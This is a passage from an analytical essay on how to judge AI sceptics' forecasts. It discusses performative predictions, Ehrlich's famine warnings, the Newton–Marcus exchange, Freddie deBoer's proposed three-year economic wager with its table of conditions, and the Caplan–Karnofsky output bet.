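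Expectations also clearly have effects, as Moore's law had on chipmakers, but these effects often favour the promoters. Promises about AI have attracted hundreds of billions of dollars, which have paid for computing power and researchers and so made the promises more likely to come true. A critic who believes in performativity, the idea that predictions can help bring about what they predict, should therefore expect more from a heavily promoted technology than someone who ignores this effect. How much more has to be determined from evidence, because heavy investment doesn't always succeed. By Marcus's figure, Cruise put $9 billion into driverless cars, and General Motors still shut down its taxi operation.

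Nor does performativity make an accurate forecast impossible. Let f be the probability of a crash that an influential critic publishes, and p(f) the probability once investors have read it. Suppose that the chance would be 60% with no warning and that investors' caution reduces it in proportion to the warning:

p(f) = 0.6 − 0.4f

If the critic publishes 60%, people's reaction lowers the chance to 36%, so the forecast is too high. The critic can instead publish a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. Setting the published forecast f equal to the resulting chance p(f) gives f = 0.6/1.4, or about 43%. Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction varies smoothly with the warning. These numbers are invented. Most critics have so few followers among investors that they could ignore the correction.

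Warnings sometimes prevent what they describe, but an author who claims this needs evidence that people acted on the warning and that the disaster would otherwise have come. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. Luu had guessed that Ehrlich would later credit the warnings with averting the crisis, but Ehrlich said in 2015 that the book's language would be "even more apocalyptic today".

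The defence that people heeded the warning also fits AI bubbles poorly. Investors did not heed the warnings of 2024, since the largest technology companies went on to spend far more. A bubble warning that investors do heed tends to come true, because they sell their shares and prices fall. The defence fits warnings about harm better. If a critic says that an unsafe product will injure people and a regulator then removes it, the absence of injuries doesn't mean the forecast failed. The critic can make the claim testable by stating the condition, as in "unless regulators act, this will happen by 2028", and a scorer can then set it aside if regulators acted.

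The premises are partly true, but they don't support the conclusion. They show that accuracy is the wrong test for some critiques and an incomplete test for others.

### Advice that depends on failure

The reply is no defence when an author bases advice on a prediction that AI will fail. Nobody would excuse Ehrlich's advice on famine, for example, by saying that he was analysing the discourse of population. Having decided that famine in India was inevitable, he called in 1967 for an end to emergency food aid, and he later endorsed a plan to abandon "hopeless" countries, including India and Egypt. Both went on to grow far more food. Luu cites the journalist Dan Gardner's judgement that, if governments had followed the plan, both countries would almost certainly have suffered famines.

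Most advice about AI has lower stakes, but its logic can be the same. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* urges policymakers to resist the industry's hype, on the premise that people overestimate what AI can do and have inflated a huge speculative bubble as a result. Part of this advice holds even if the premise is wrong and AI works superbly. Limits on bank lending for data centres could still be prudent, because investors can overpay for something good. But a government that assumed AI was weak would also prepare less for what strong AI might do, and whether that is wise depends entirely on whether the premise is accurate.

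Marcus handles this better than most. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he writes that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns but not "the entire species", and that even a 5% chance of his being wrong is reason to start regulating now. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

p × L > c

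At a probability of 5%, a precaution is worth taking when the loss it would prevent is more than 20 times its cost. Such advice doesn't require the forecast to be right, so a failed forecast does little to weaken it.

Some people who dislike AI have reached a similar view. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026), the programmer Alice Cecile tells other opponents of AI that nobody can uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and that its critics must deal with the facts "as they stand, not as we wish they were". She says her friends had spent months bitterly divided over what those facts were.

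### Newton against the sceptics

Casey Newton, who co-hosts the podcast Hard Fork, published the best-known attack on AI scepticism in his newsletter Platformer in December 2024. *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* sorts critics into two camps. One thinks AI is "fake and sucks", and the other, which includes Newton and many people who work on AI, thinks it is real and dangerous.

According to Newton, sceptics in the first camp argue that language models can't become superintelligent because they only predict text, and that making them larger brings diminishing returns. They consider these limits permanent because the approach is flawed, and say companies might never find a way around them. They conclude that Silicon Valley will probably never recover its investment. Newton responded by citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend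 the next year, and a list of uses that ran from detecting scams to piecing together the epic of Gilgamesh. He argued that the sceptics focused on AI's weaknesses while its developers kept extending what it could do.

Newton associated the view with Marcus, who replied the next day that he did not hold it. Marcus believed that AGI would come, though not soon, and that language models would survive as one tool among many. He had no doubt that AI was real, and he used speech recognition and navigation almost daily. He also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, because a stupid system can spread propaganda or help aim a weapon. He complained that Newton's list of achievements mixed chatbots with systems that might work quite differently, although Newton had said he meant generative AI.

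Marcus was right that Newton had misdescribed him. Several others also objected to Newton's two camps. Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, links to a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Newton's version is a problem for scoring because it combines claims from many people, so a grade for the combined position would not describe any real critic's record.

In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf says Newton was arguing that the first camp is immune to evidence. This is half true of Marcus. He admitted in his second reply that computers had solved Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, sooner than he expected. But when Newton pointed out that GPT-4 had answered the questions that earlier models failed, Marcus repeated his old distinction between fixing examples and fixing a class of errors, and said that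 no model had "remotely robustly solved" physical or psychological reasoning. The distinction is sound, but "robustly" has no threshold, so the standard can always be raised. A better version of the claim would require a model to get 95% right on 200 new questions written after its release. With that many questions, chance would move the score by only about three percentage points either way.

Newton's own position is no easier to test. He concluded that AI would transform human life, "potentially quite radically", but didn't say when or how to measure it. His strongest evidence was about use, which Marcus had never denied, and about spending, which shows what companies believe. In hindsight, he was right that the most capable AI systems were improving, and anyone who took comfort in the idea that AI would soon disappear was badly mistaken. But his essay deserves little credit as a forecast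 because it made hardly any predictions specific enough to check.

### DeBoer's wager

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would remain normal for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him explaining that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas "fuzzy terms like AGI" let people change the criteria later. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which would have to hold on 14 February 2029 for him to win.

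| Subject | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Labour market | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category down by half or more |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation averaging between −2% and 18% a year |
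| Companies | Median profit margin of the Fortune 500 between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Professional and business employment down at most 35%; software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers together down at most 45%; median real wage in computing down at most 60%; college graduates' wage premium at least 30% |
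| Inequality | Gini coefficient (0 for perfect equality, 1 for one person having everything) below 0.60; top 1% with under 35% of income; top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down at most 40% relative to the mean |

Manifold's traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning the bet, and Kling, an economist, gave him about 60%. Those figures are surprisingly low for such wide bands. If the 17 conditions were independent, each would need only a 97% chance of holding, since 0.97¹⁷ is about 0.60. Several traders thought most of the conditions were far safer than that, and worried mainly about the one on occupational categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has both broad and very narrow categories, and if the narrow ones count, a collapse in work for interpreters alone might lose deBoer the bet. He could have removed much of that risk by specifying the broad categories.

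Critics of the wager complained that deBoer could win even if unemployment reached 17% and a third of professional jobs vanished. Most of the 10% to 20% unemployment range that Dario Amodei had warned of would also have counted as normal. In a comment under Kling's post, the wager's author explained that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI. He had found it hard to set limits that a revolution would break but an ordinary disaster would not.

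Alexander declined the three-year bet. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that he expected AGI in the early 2030s, with effects this large perhaps a few years later, and would gladly make the same bet for 2036. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), deBoer called that a motte-and-bailey, meaning an extravagant claim that someone swaps for a modest one under pressure. The charge is fair against people who had promised mass unemployment within a couple of years. It is weaker against Alexander, whose stated timetable implied that deBoer would probably win in 2029. Because both of them expected that result, the bet could do little to show who was right. A 2036 bet would have tested their disagreement better, but as of mid-February 2026 they had not agreed on terms.

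Neither a win nor a loss would test deBoer's deeper claim that models parrot rather than reason. The economy could stay normal because companies are slow to reorganise, even if models reason well, and it could be transformed by systems that he would still call parrots.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a long-term bet with Holden Karnofsky, described in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world's real output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years would require growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky wanted the bet to capture the idea that AI will make the world extremely strange, and wrote that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period. But the terms don't mention AI, so he would also win if a nuclear war halved output. Caplan judges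 whether either threshold has plausibly been met.
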